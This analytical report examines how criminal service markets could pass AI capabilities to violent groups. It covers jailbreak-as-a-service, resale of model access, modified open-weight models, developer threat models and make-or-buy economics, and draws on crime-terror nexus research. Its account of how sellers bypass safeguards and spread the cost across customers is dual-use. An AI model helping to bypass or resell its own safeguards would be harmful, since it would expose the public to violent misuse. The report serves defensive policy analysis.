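# Criminal Service Markets and the Transfer of Dangerous AI Capabilities to Violent Groups

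## What threat models assume about how attackers gain capability

A violent group can learn to use an AI system itself or pay someone who already knows how. Here, "violent group" means any non-state organisation, cell or lone attacker that uses violence for political, religious or ideological ends. For example, a cell might have four members, none of whom can program or has ever got a chatbot to answer a question it should refuse. They could pay a seller a monthly fee for a commercial AI model that no longer refuses such questions. If they did not understand the answers, they could pay a second person to explain them. No member would have become better at using AI, but the cell might now be able to do something it could not do a month earlier. Economists call the choice between developing a capability inside an organisation and obtaining it from outsiders the make-or-buy decision.

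Companies that build the most advanced AI systems try to anticipate attackers with threat models, which are explicit accounts of who might cause a harm, with what means, and through which steps. They then try to measure uplift, the increase in a person's or group's chance of completing a harmful task compared with what they could do without the AI system. Both depend on assumptions about the attacker. If attackers have to acquire every skill themselves, testers can give an AI model to unskilled people and see how far they get. If attackers can buy skills, that test may underestimate uplift, because a hired specialist could do far more with the model than the group's own members could. It may also overestimate uplift if the group could have hired the same specialist before AI models existed, since the model then adds less than it seems to.

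### Which parts of a capability a criminal can sell

An AI-enabled capability consists of information, access to a model that will discuss the task, practised skill, materials, and execution, and some of these are easier to sell than others.

Information is the easiest to trade, since copies cost nothing and buyer and seller never have to meet. Access to a model is nearly as easy, because the seller can share an account or run a website that relays the customer's requests to the model. Skill is harder, because much of it is tacit knowledge that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. A buyer can hire someone who has the skill, but that person may talk, cheat or turn out to work for the police. Criminals also trade materials. Broekaert and Clarke (2025), in *The Crime-Terror Nexus*, describe the arrest in May 2025 of a man with links to a Danish gang over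 the purchase of three drones intended for an attack by Hamas. Physical goods leave a trail of suppliers and delivery addresses, though, while software access leaves much less evidence. A group can also hire people to carry out parts of an attack, but anyone who takes on the last steps will probably work out what they are for.

Someone who sells only information or access may never learn the buyer's purpose. A broker, who connects buyers and sellers in an illegal market and often hides each from the other, can help keep that purpose from the seller.

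Unlike a stolen manual, a good model can answer follow-up questions and find the user's mistakes, so it may turn some of the skill an attack requires into information. One sign of a dangerous model in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is advice "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts" that lets a non-specialist troubleshoot successfully. How much such advice helps with hands-on tasks is an empirical question, and the answer determines how much capability a cell gets for its monthly fee.

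### How model access reaches the criminal market

Developers protect their models against misuse with safeguards such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give answers its safeguards should have blocked. Finding one that works on a well-defended model can take skill and patience, but a person using a jailbreak that somebody else found may need neither.

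Criminals have long sold or rented criminal tools, access and labour to customers who lack them, a trade known as crime-as-a-service. In the AI version, jailbreak-as-a-service, customers pay for access to a commercial AI model whose safeguards the seller has already bypassed. The developer still runs the model, so it can notice the traffic, close the account and fix the vulnerability. Sellers can also resell ordinary access, which requires no jailbreak. The customer gets an account in another person's name, which helps anyone the developer has banned or would have refused.

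An open-weight model is different because anyone can download its parameters and run it outside the developer's control. A modified open model is one that somebody has altered to stop it refusing harmful requests, and no developer can switch it off. Someone selling access to such a model may offer little more than convenience, such as hosting and a payment page.

Whether criminal markets pass dangerous AI capabilities to violent groups depends on the crime-terror nexus, the links between terrorism and ordinary crime. These links range from single purchases to shared members and merged organisations. Broekaert and Clarke also count imitation, as when terrorists take up a criminal trade themselves. Imitation involves no seller, so it matters here mainly as the alternative to buying.

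### How the developers describe the attacker

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns models that could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain such weapons and use them with catastrophic results. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, and it assumes a well-resourced team, for instance one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. A model crosses it by enabling the team to do work that would otherwise "require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists", and Anthropic puts the number of such specialists at something like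 hundreds.

That wording is recent. The February text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as the example of who might benefit. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May to "better track the threat model of concern".

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law, while its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules. Both have a biological and chemical threshold for help to "novice" actors, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and a higher one for a model that lets "an expert" develop a highly dangerous novel threat. For cyberattacks, the middle tier of the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to uplift for "small organizations". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported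 on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. That framework was still in use on September 1, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability.

In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons concerns uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" and does not mention education or training. The cyber threshold does not specify an actor, only "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" for additional harm at severe scale.

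Wording like this can reflect one or more of three assumptions: that attackers are limited mainly by their own skill, that each attacker must defeat the safeguards personally, and that analysts can assess criminals and terrorists separately. None of the companies explicitly makes all three.

### Is the attacker's own skill the bottleneck?

OpenAI comes closest to assuming that attackers gain capability by using a model themselves. Its novice threshold compares what a person with basic training can do with the model to what the same person could do with the tools of 2021. A novice who hires a competent chemist fits this threshold poorly, because the pair has more than a novice's skills. The expert threshold applies only to novel threats, so a hired expert who uses a model to make a known agent meets neither threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* even puts a model that "lowers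 barriers to experts" in the lowest tier, alongside one that offers minor uplift.

In practice the gap is narrower than it looks, because the thresholds determine when a company must add safeguards, and those safeguards apply to every user, including anyone paid to help an attacker. A model that can guide a novice through a known threat has already triggered them. Assumptions about the attacker matter most for models just below the threshold and for tests that recruit only novices.

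Anthropic's lower threshold also rests on the attacker's background, although the words "groups" and "obtain" could cover a group that buys the capability. Its higher threshold plainly does not assume that attackers work alone, because it compares using the model with recruiting an expert. The model is dangerous at that level because it can replace an expert whom almost nobody could hire. So Anthropic has considered hired expertise at the highest level, where candidates number in the hundreds. An ordinary hacker or a chemist in debt is much easier to find, but the lower threshold includes no comparison with a group that hires one.

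Of the threat models, Google's fits a market best because it defines attackers by their resources rather than their skill. An actor with a modest budget can buy whatever it lacks. But Google does not describe the "reference scenarios" behind its threshold, so readers cannot tell whether anyone in them buys anything.

OpenAI tracks a risk under the *Preparedness Framework* only if it is "net new", meaning that the same actor could not have produced the outcome at that scale or cost with "existing tools and resources", such as those of 2021. If a specialist for hire counts as an existing resource, some AI-enabled plots are no longer new. A plot could still qualify if AI made it much cheaper, because the test includes cost. That seems the right way to treat a market, but it requires some idea of what hiring the specialist used to cost.

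### Who has to defeat the safeguards?

The companies' wording implies that every attacker must find their own jailbreak, though none of them states this. Google says it might judge its protections by, for example, tests which suggest that "threat actors are unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards". In that sentence, the person who wants to do harm is also the person who breaks the model. Anthropic wants developers to show that "individual users and relatively small teams" will not become significantly more dangerous through "their usage of product surfaces" or through stolen model weights. Someone who reaches the model through a reseller is using the product, but the account, the payment details and perhaps the jailbreak belong to another person.

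A seller can spread the work of breaking a model across many customers. Suppose a jailbreak takes a specialist two weeks, which would put off most small cells. Divided among two hundred paying customers, that is well under an hour of work each, and the customers can be fraudsters with no interest in violence. A developer who asks only whether a small team would manage the two weeks of work therefore overlooks the seller.

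Anthropic expects a strong case that its safeguards are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent", a standard that bears directly on sellers. A lone attacker might need only one answer, so a jailbreak that stopped working the next day would be enough, but a subscription business needs access that lasts. If developers met the standard, they would hurt the service seller more than the patient amateur. For novel weapons, Anthropic extends the standard to well-resourced and well-staffed attackers and adds modified model weights to the list of routes they might use.

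Google allows for shared effort elsewhere. It notes that outsiders may put far more work into drawing capabilities out of a model than its own risk assessors do, and its list of possible protections includes account moderation, user verification and the patching of jailbreaks. OpenAI's incident detection covers "off-platform activity", which could include a seller's advertising. These measures would make sense if attackers used middlemen, although none of the thresholds mentions them.

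Open-weight models are a harder problem because buyers don't care which company's model they use. Google treats the extra risk from its own release as probably low if similarly capable models with few protections are already public. That is reasonable for one company's decision, but across the industry it means that buyers can get whatever the least-protected capable model provides, while every other developer can correctly say that its own model added little risk. Anthropic makes much the same point about developers with weak protections setting the pace. It requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report when an argument from marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

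### Criminals and terrorists on separate pages

This assumption is the least visible of the three because it lies in how the documents are organised. The companies sort risks by type of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* pairs its biological and chemical threshold with a warning about "terror events by non-state actors". It pairs its lower cyber threshold with a warning about a greater volume of existing cyberattacks, which mostly concerns criminals and states. Anthropic has no separate cyber threshold. None of the companies claims that the two populations are entirely separate, and general phrases like "threat actors" and "malicious actors" cover both. But a service built for fraud and later rented by a violent group does not clearly fit either category.

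Broekaert and Clarke think that shared technologies and marketplaces are drawing criminals and terrorists closer together, though they concede that data on these links are fragmented and scarce. The key points printed with their essay recommend following networks of actors instead of single types of threat. In their examples, drones and cryptocurrencies have given violent groups new things to buy from criminals, but have also let some groups manage without criminals, through published guides and direct online fundraising. AI could do the same, because a model that any supporter can use from a phone leaves a middleman with less to sell.

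Separate assessment is therefore a reasonable first approximation only if such purchases are rare and no single purchase could be enough for a catastrophe.

### The criticism that laboratories neglect conventional attacks

All of these thresholds concern unusual weapons, large cyberattacks, or harms such as mass manipulation and loss of control over AI. Most terrorists use guns and explosives. *Overlooking the obvious*, a 2026 Breaking Defense opinion piece by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that AI laboratories have neglected the most likely abuse of their systems while preparing for the most disastrous. Brobst cites reports that militants already consult AI when they plan attacks. He wants the companies to treat conventional threats about as seriously as CBRN threats, to work with police and intelligence agencies on suspicious accounts,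 and above all to tighten safeguards on questions about conventional weapons, including requests to translate military manuals.

His central argument compares pairs of attacks. The Boston Marathon bombing killed 5 people by his count and the Oklahoma City bombing 168; the San Bernardino shooting killed 14 and the Paris attacks 130. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can assist with. Two hand-picked pairs are weak evidence, and one of them partly counts against his argument. By his own account, the Oklahoma City bombers drew on military training as well as books, and training provides practised skill, which a chatbot conveys least well.

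The frameworks do have a gap on conventional attacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which all but excludes such attacks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a far lower threshold, which includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. The Oklahoma City and Paris attacks would both have met that death threshold. Yet the framework has no tier for guns or explosives, which is hard to explain unless OpenAI thinks a model could not contribute materially to such an attack.

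Companies also address harms that their catastrophic-risk frameworks leave out. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below its severity bar, and Anthropic refers other concerns to its usage policy. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a community safety report of October 30, 2026 under the cover title "An update on violence prevention". Conventional attacks, however, have no published threshold that would oblige a company to test for them and hold back a model that failed.

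Where safeguards are weak, a violent group has little reason to pay for a way around them, because the ordinary product is enough. If the laboratories took Brobst's advice and tightened their safeguards on conventional weapons, fewer attackers would get help directly, but some of those turned away would have a reason to look for a seller.

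## When a violent group would buy rather than build

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained why companies do not buy everything they need. Using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree terms and check the result. When those costs are high or hard to predict, it can be cheaper to employ people and tell them what to do. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson asked which purchases are most likely to go wrong, paying particular attention to investments that have value only within one relationship. Once a supplier has built a machine that only one customer wants, that customer can push for a lower price, and a customer with no other supplier is just as vulnerable. Companies therefore tend to buy standard goods and do specialised work themselves.

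A subscription to an AI service is a highly standardized product, since a fraudster and a terrorist get the same thing. The work of a chemist who spends months on one group's plot is specific to that group. Nobody else wants it, the group cannot easily find a replacement, and by the end the chemist and the group could each send the other to prison. By Williamson's reasoning, the group would do better to build, by recruiting the chemist as a member, than to buy the work by the hour.

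### Trading without courts

A cell that pays for a jailbreak and gets nothing cannot sue, as a company that receives faulty goods can. The sociologist Diego Gambetta, in *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), treats this as a basic problem of criminal life, because criminals need trustworthy partners more than other people do and have less reason to expect them. They look for signals that a cheat or an undercover officer would find hard to fake, such as a prison record, and they sometimes hold compromising information about each other as security. These methods require the parties to know each other, so they don't help a cell buying from a stranger online.

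Herley and Florêncio (2009), in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, examined trade between strangers without such security on the internet chat channels where criminals advertised stolen card numbers and hacking tools. They started from George Akerlof's theory of the "market for lemons", named after bad used cars. In their version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A seller will accept any price above an item's quality, and a buyer who knew the quality would pay up to one and a half times as much, so every item has a willing buyer. But only the seller can see the quality. At a price of 0.6, sellers offer only items of quality 0.6 or less, so the average quality is 0.3 and a buyer will pay only 0.45. The same shortfall occurs at every price, so nobody trades.

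Buyers in criminal markets also face "rippers", sellers who take the money and deliver nothing. Herley and Florêncio compare them to a tax on every transaction. In their example, a stolen card number sells for $3.50 and would yield $35 on average after banks have blocked most of the fraud. If buyers insist on doubling their money, that price makes sense only if 80 per cent of the numbers on offer come from rippers. The 80 per cent figure is illustrative, because none of the studies they drew on had observed a completed sale.

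Reputation gave little protection on those channels. A seller accused of cheating could return under a new name, and cheats could slander honest rivals. Buyers did better if they found a seller who delivered and stayed with them. Coase's argument applies here too, because a heavy enough tax on market trades pushes people into lasting alliances. Herley and Florêncio infer that the underground economy has two tiers. Organised gangs trade among themselves and probably make most of the money, while newcomers and others without connections deal with the rippers. A violent group with no criminal contacts would start in the lower tier.

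Their argument applies only partly to AI services. A stolen card loses most of its value if the seller sells it to five other people, but six customers can use the same jailbreak, at least until the developer notices. A customer can also see within a minute whether a model refuses, although a novice can't tell whether its answers are correct or whether the "leading commercial model" is really a weaker open-weight one. Fraudsters would find out fairly quickly because their phishing emails would bring in less money, while a cell planning a single attack might find out only when the attack failed.

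A buyer risks more from an informer, who can bring down the whole group, than from a cheat, who wastes its money and time. *Technology and the Crime-Terror Nexus* recounts how Mansour Arbabsiar, whom it describes as a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, offered a supposed member of the Zetas drug cartel $1.5 million in 2011 to murder the Saudi ambassador to the United States. The man was an informant for the US Drug Enforcement Administration.

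Reducing one of these dangers tends to increase the other. A group that keeps using one reliable supplier gives that supplier more chances to identify it and more to tell the police. If everyone stays anonymous, the supplier learns less, but the group cannot tell an honest seller from a scammer using a new name.

### A rule for the decision

All these costs fit into one comparison. A group that wants to do as well as possible by its own lights should buy if

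qV − P − dL > bV − B

V is the value of success to the group. A bought capability works with probability q, and a home-built one with probability b. P is the price of buying, and B is the cost of building. The deal exposes the group with probability d, and L is what the group would then lose, including the attack it could no longer carry out.

Suppose, for illustration, that V is 100, q is 0.5, P is 5, L is 100, b is 0.2 and B is 10. Building is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 10, or 10. Buying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 5 − 100d, or 45 − 100d, so it is the better choice when d is below 0.35.

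| Illustrative case | q | d | Value of buying | Value of building | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.3 | 15 | 10 | Buy |
| Riskier deal | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 10 | Build |
| Fraud halves the chance that the purchase works | 0.25 | 0.3 | −10 | 10 | Build |
| Anonymous market: less exposure, more fraud | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15 | 10 | Buy |

In the last row, the greater secrecy of an anonymous market exactly offsets the greater risk of being cheated there. Slightly different numbers could make either effect larger, so the existence of anonymous markets is weak evidence that violent groups will use them.

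At the starting point, the price would have to double before the group lost interest in buying. A rise in d from 0.3 to 0.35 or a fall in q from 0.5 to 0.45 would have the same effect. One ripper among every ten sellers would be enough to lower q by that much. Price matters less than trust when the purchase is cheap compared with what the group hopes to gain, so a few arrests or well-publicised swindles could put off violent buyers more than a large price rise.

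AI can also make building more attractive. If the group's own members can get useful help from an ordinary chatbot, b rises. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.3, building is worth 20 and the group no longer needs a seller. Demand for a seller should therefore be strongest where safeguards stop the group's members from getting help from AI, but not the seller.

The comparison leaves out the option of doing neither. A group whose b is only 0.05 would lose 5 by building, so its alternatives to buying are giving up the idea or attacking with weapons it already understands. If a shooting is worth 20 to the group, it has no reason to buy or build anything in this example. Attacking with familiar weapons is probably the most important alternative in practice, given how many terrorists use guns and explosives.

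Groups also care about more than the chance of success, cost and exposure. Parcels (2022), in *Terrorist Financing Innovation in the Crime-Terror Nexus*, lists six criteria that the scholar Michael Freeman thinks terrorists use to choose how to raise money: quantity, security, reliability, simplicity, control and legitimacy. Reliability is close to q, security is close to d, and a simple method has a low B. The rule has no symbol for control or legitimacy. A religious movement may dislike depending on drug dealers, even reliable ones, and its supporters may dislike it more. One could add that distaste to P, though nobody knows how large it is for any particular group.

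### How a seller spreads the cost of a bypass

Suppose a bypass takes $4,000 of skilled work, again an invented figure. An attacker working alone has to do all of that work or pay someone else to do it. A seller who finds 200 customers can recover the cost by charging each of them $20. If the developer fixes the vulnerability after only 20 customers have paid, the seller would have had to charge each of them $200 to break even.

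The seller's cost per customer is the cost of developing the bypass divided by the number of customers served before it stops working. An AI developer can raise this figure by making a bypass harder to develop or by closing it sooner. A $4,000 bypass that serves 200 customers costs the seller $20 per customer. Doubling the development cost to $8,000 raises that to $40, and so does closing the original bypass after 100 customers. Sellers also have running costs and want a profit, so their actual prices have to be observed.

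A $200 charge would hardly deter people planning a mass killing, but it might well deter a fraudster who expected to make $100 from the subscription, and violent customers depend on fraudsters to share the cost. If enough ordinary customers left that only four people paid before the repair, each would have to cover $1,000, and most sellers would move to other work. Repeated repairs also hurt a violent group directly, because a project lasting months needs a service that lasts as long, and every interruption lowers q.

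None of this works against a modified open model, which no developer can repair. The seller can keep spreading the original cost over new customers until the price is little more than the cost of running the model. The capability of the best such model then limits what the seller can offer.

### Why practised skill is hard to sell

The National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010) draws on Michael Kenney's five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, where he interviewed many militants and dozens of officials. It uses two Greek words for what militants had to learn. *Techne* is technical knowledge that a manual or instructor can set out in steps, and it is the same everywhere. *Métis*, which corresponds to tacit knowledge, is the practical sense that people develop by doing something repeatedly, and it varies from place to place. Kenney contrasts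 the petty criminals whose bombs worked in the 2005 attacks on London's transport system with the far better educated doctors whose car bombings in London and Glasgow failed in 2007.

Skills learned in one setting do not always carry over to another. Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia before al-Qaida chose them as pilots for the attacks of September 11, 2001. They struggled to rent a flat in California and did not finish flight school, and al-Qaida replaced them as pilots with men who had lived in Germany for years. A seller could have given Hazmi and Mihdhar a flying textbook, but not the experience of living in the West for several years.

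Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, concluded that online material spreads techne (abstract technical knowledge) well but practical experience badly, and suggested this as one likely reason Islamist terrorists had made so little use of the internet for training. That was long before AI chatbots, which can correct a user's mistakes. But the user still has to describe those mistakes, and beginners often fail to notice what matters. The older research does show that tests should focus on the part of a plot where people have to work with their hands or judge a situation on the spot.

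RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a study of how terrorist groups learn, makes a similar distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. It opens with the Provisional IRA's decision to make its own mortars instead of looking for them on the international arms market. Early shells went far off course or failed to explode, and some blew up in the tube and killed the people firing them. The group's engineers kept changing the design, and years later the group used mortars to attack the prime minister's residence in Downing Street and to kill nine officers at a police station in Newry.

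The IRA began with a low b and a high B, and on a narrow calculation it probably should have bought. By building instead, it gained a capability it could reuse and improve. RAND describes organisational learning as acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing knowledge, so that the group can lose a member without losing the skill. Renting an AI service doesn't store such knowledge in the group, which may lose the capability when the subscription ends.

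This changes the decision for a group planning a long campaign. In the illustrative example with d at 0.3, each purchase is worth 15, while building subtracts 10 once and then adds 20 for each attack. For one attack, buying is worth 15 and building 10. For two, both are worth 30. For three, building is worth 50 and buying 45, even if practice never raises b. Small cells that expect to strike once should therefore be more inclined to buy than established organisations. RAND also observes that small organisations look outside more often because they seldom have all the knowledge they need among their own members.

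But building also risks exposure. Kenney found that militants had to practise to become competent, but practice could bring them to the attention of police or neighbours. Some trainers waited until the last day before letting students fire a weapon, which kept the training secret but left the students unskilled. This risk is part of B in the rule, so pressure on training can push a group towards the market. If practice added a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, the cost of building in the example would rise from 10 to 20, building would be worth nothing, and the group would buy at any d below 0.45.

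Violent groups sometimes sell skills to each other. A study of 11 terrorist groups found that several traded techniques despite having little ideology in common (RAND, 2007). Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian group, trained militants in the southern Philippines to make and set off bombs, and received safe havens in return. The IRA trained the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) in explosives, mortars and guerrilla tactics. In return, the IRA received cash and the use of a large area, free of government troops, where it could test its weapons. *Technology and the Crime-Terror Nexus* puts the payment at $2 million.

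These deals show that tacit knowledge can be sold. They required experienced people who travelled to the customer, time to practise, and territory where the police could not interrupt. Both sides were known organisations with reputations to lose, which made it easier for them to trust each other. A cell in a European city has almost none of these advantages, and $2 million is far more than a monthly subscription costs.

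A customer can avoid the difficulty of learning a skill by paying someone who has it to do the job. Parcels mentions that the Colombian drug trafficker Pablo Escobar hired the ELN, a guerrilla group, to plant car bombs. The ELN used its own skill, so Escobar's men did not need to learn anything, although Parcels presents the deal as a trade in tacit knowledge.

### How purchases enter a risk estimate

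To judge whether its safeguards are good enough, a developer needs to combine all this into an estimate of harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit method for doing so. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The one in the paper concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help with large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

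They calculate yearly risk as

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The chance that an attempt succeeds after t days of work is p(t), and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across all attempts. The uplift from the assistant is the value of R with the assistant deployed minus the value without it.

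Safeguards add a delay to this calculation. Suppose a plot needs answers to 60 requests and a novice can use three a day. With an assistant that has no safeguards, the novice would have everything in 20 days. If getting around safeguards takes another 100 days, the novice needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success, and most novices will have given up by then. If the novice can instead find a working service that bypasses the safeguards in two days, the total falls to 22 days, even though the safeguards would still delay a novice working alone by 100 days.

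Clymer and colleagues partly anticipate this. In their example, the developer pays a red team to try to defeat its safeguards so that it can measure how well they work. The red team may buy jailbreaks on black markets with the resources a novice would have, and the testing continues after release. The developer also buys up jailbreaks itself if the price falls to what a novice might conceivably spend. That should work when someone offers the jailbreak for sale. It works less well when the seller keeps the jailbreak and rents out access, although the developer can subscribe under another name.

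The number of attempts is a weaker point. Clymer and colleagues hold it fixed and treat each attempt as independent. They also simulate the release of a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request, and assume that this does not change how often people make attempts. In their example run, risk crosses the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer has allowed itself one month to respond, so it has time to spare. A cheap, well-advertised service could use up that time by attracting groups that would otherwise never have tried.

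A market can raise risk by increasing the number of capable attempts, even if most of the groups that consider using it get nothing that works. As an invented example, suppose ten groups a year make an attempt, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, for an expected 0.1 successes a year. Forty more groups would try if they could rent help. Ten of them decide that buying is worth the risk, and rippers cheat five of those. The other five get a good service that gives each a 2 per cent chance of success, which adds another 0.1. The expected number of successes has doubled, although 35 of the 40 potential customers never obtained anything that worked.

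The assumption of independence also fails. If five groups use the same service, one repair by the developer or one police raid can stop all five at once, and one good jailbreak can help them all. Sharing a service leaves the average the same but makes both very bad and very quiet years more likely.

Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They accept that some of its assumptions are false but say a developer can compensate with cautious estimates. A developer worried about criminal markets could enter a higher value for *a*, but to know how much higher, it would need to know how often violent groups buy from criminals.

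### What the evidence should show

If this reasoning is right, violent groups should buy goods and access far more readily than skills. Records should show many purchases of weapons, explosives, forged papers and accounts, while groups should gain skills mostly through recruits, allies and criminals who join them. A series of cases in which small cells paid strangers to teach them difficult techniques would be strong evidence against this. The records probably exaggerate the difference somewhat, because police can document seized goods more easily than conversations in which someone teaches a skill.

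Sellers would probably also avoid customers they know to be terrorists, because a small sale is not worth the risk of a terrorism investigation. If selling a $20 subscription adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a prison sentence that the seller would pay $100,000 to avoid, the expected cost is $100, five times the price. This restraint comes from self-interest, so it should be weaker where the payment is large or the police cannot reach the seller. Sellers who share the group's beliefs might ignore the risk. Evidence that ordinary criminals knowingly sold to terrorists at the usual price would suggest that the restraint hardly exists.

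Automating a service should make sales to terrorists more likely, even if sellers are as cautious as ever. *Technology and the Crime-Terror Nexus* gives the hypothetical case of an online arms dealer who opposes terrorism but does not know that a customer belongs to a jihadist group. That dealer still has to pack and send each order, whereas the operator of an AI service need not do anything for an individual customer, because software takes the payment and passes on the questions. If serving a terrorist has an expected cost of $100 and one customer in 10,000 is a terrorist, the expected cost is one cent per customer, and no operator would spend much on screening to avoid that.

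The customer still runs some risk, because the service may keep records that police later seize, and the developer of a resold commercial model may see the questions even if it does not know who asked them. But conscience and fear of a terrorism charge can deter a seller only if the seller knows something about the customer. If this prediction is right, investigators should find violent users among the customers of services that criminals built for fraud, with no sign that the operators knew. It is wrong if operators read their customers' questions and turn violent users away. It is also wrong if militants hardly ever appear among the customers because free chatbots already give them what they want.

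## Statistical studies of ties between terrorists and criminals

Researchers have counted terrorist organisations that work with criminal ones, ties between individuals, and terrorists who used to be criminals, but none of the main datasets measures how often violent groups buy from criminals. Much of this work tests or disputes the crime-terror continuum, an idea that the security researcher Tamara Makarenko developed in the early 2000s.

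In *The Crime-Terror Continuum*, Makarenko (2005) described a continuum from organised crime to terrorism, along which a group can move. Near the ends, criminals and terrorists form alliances, which range from a single deal to a lasting partnership. An alliance can provide practical support, such as a smuggling route, or expert knowledge (Makarenko's examples include bomb-making). Closer to the middle, a group adopts the other side's methods, as when terrorists traffic drugs or traffickers plant bombs. In the middle, crime and terrorism merge in one organisation with both political and commercial aims. Where the state is weak enough, such an organisation can take over territory, which she calls the "black hole" syndrome.

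Terrorists and criminals can buy capabilities from each other through alliances or build their own by adopting each other's methods. Makarenko thought groups would build if they could, because allies disagree about priorities, distrust each other, defect and sometimes become competitors. By her account, the FARC in Colombia allied itself with drug traffickers from 1982 to 1994 and then spent five years developing its own criminal capacity. A group may therefore buy a capability only until it can build its own.

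### How often organisations cooperate

Phillips and Schiele (2023), in *Dogs and Cats Living Together?*, searched books, journals, government reports and newspapers for evidence that any of 395 terrorist groups from around the world had cooperated with organised crime between 1998 and 2005. They found it for 50 groups, or about one in eight.

They deliberately counted only sustained cooperation, so a group that bought one crate of rifles from a gang would count as not cooperating. They also recorded only whether a group cooperated, not which side was buying. The Basque separatist group ETA, which got weapons and false papers from the Neapolitan Camorra, scores the same as al-Qaida in the Islamic Maghreb, which they describe as the seller, protecting smuggling routes for criminals in the Sahel. Mullins and Wither (2016), in *Terrorism and Organized Crime*, doubt that the al-Qaida group's dealings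 with traffickers amounted to cooperation and suggest that it may have been taxing them. The share of groups that buy from criminals could thus be higher than one in eight, because single purchases were left out, or lower, because some of the 50 were selling or collecting tax.

Involvement in the drug trade was by far the best predictor of cooperation with organised crime. Phillips and Schiele's simplest model implies that about 79 per cent of the groups in the drug trade cooperated with organised crime, compared with about 6 per cent of the others. This is not very surprising, because it is hard to move drugs across a continent without dealing with other traffickers. They reran the analysis without the drug variable in case it was too closely tied to the cooperation they were trying to explain. For a small cell of, say, four people with no criminal business of its own, 6 per cent is probably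 the better starting point, although few of the groups on such a list resemble a cell like that.

Terrorist groups that were older, deadlier or had more terrorist allies were more likely to cooperate with criminals. In the full model, each additional ally multiplies the odds of cooperation by about 1.4, and ten more years of existence roughly double them. Neither religious ideology nor holding territory made a clear difference.

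This does not necessarily contradict the idea that small cells planning a single attack should be the keenest buyers, because such a cell would want one purchase, and this measure ignores single purchases. Phillips and Schiele suggest that older groups have members with criminal contacts and a reputation that reassures potential partners, so they may find it easier to buy even if they need it less. Part of the pattern may also come from the sources. Journalists and officials write more about old and deadly groups, and the data count a group as a "no" if nobody had written anything relevant about it.

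In *Mapping Connections and Cooperation between Terrorist and Criminal Entities*, Perliger and Palmieri (2022) studied known cases of cooperation and found that terrorists and criminals were more inclined to work together when they had compatible ethnic or religious backgrounds and operated near each other. Established terrorist groups tended to use several "low-end" forms of cooperation rather than "high-end" ones. Living nearby and sharing a religion presumably help people decide whom to trust. Someone who rents an AI model through a website needs neither, so these predictors may work less well for software than they did for guns.

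### Whether criminals shun terrorists

In *Risky Business*, Helfstein and Solomon (2014) mapped ties between people using World-Check, a commercial database that banks use to spot risky customers. They started with 40 major smugglers of drugs, arms and people, added everyone listed as an associate, and then added the associates' own associates. This "snowball" method produced 2,739 people in 122 countries, 497 of whom the database classed as terrorists. More than half of the 40 smugglers had no recorded tie to any of the others, but once both rounds of associates were included, all but 53 people belonged to a single network.

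Members of the same network do not necessarily have access to each other. In this one, 1,676 people had only one tie, and most people would have needed introductions through four to nine others to reach each other. A terrorist at the edge of the network could not directly contact an arms dealer on another continent. Brokers matter because they shorten the chain of introductions.

Forty-six per cent of the terrorists' ties were to people whom the database did not class as terrorists, most often drug traffickers. Helfstein and Solomon concluded that many criminals seem willing to deal with terrorists. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, which published the study, said more cautiously that the study provided no evidence that criminals shun terrorists because of their ideology.

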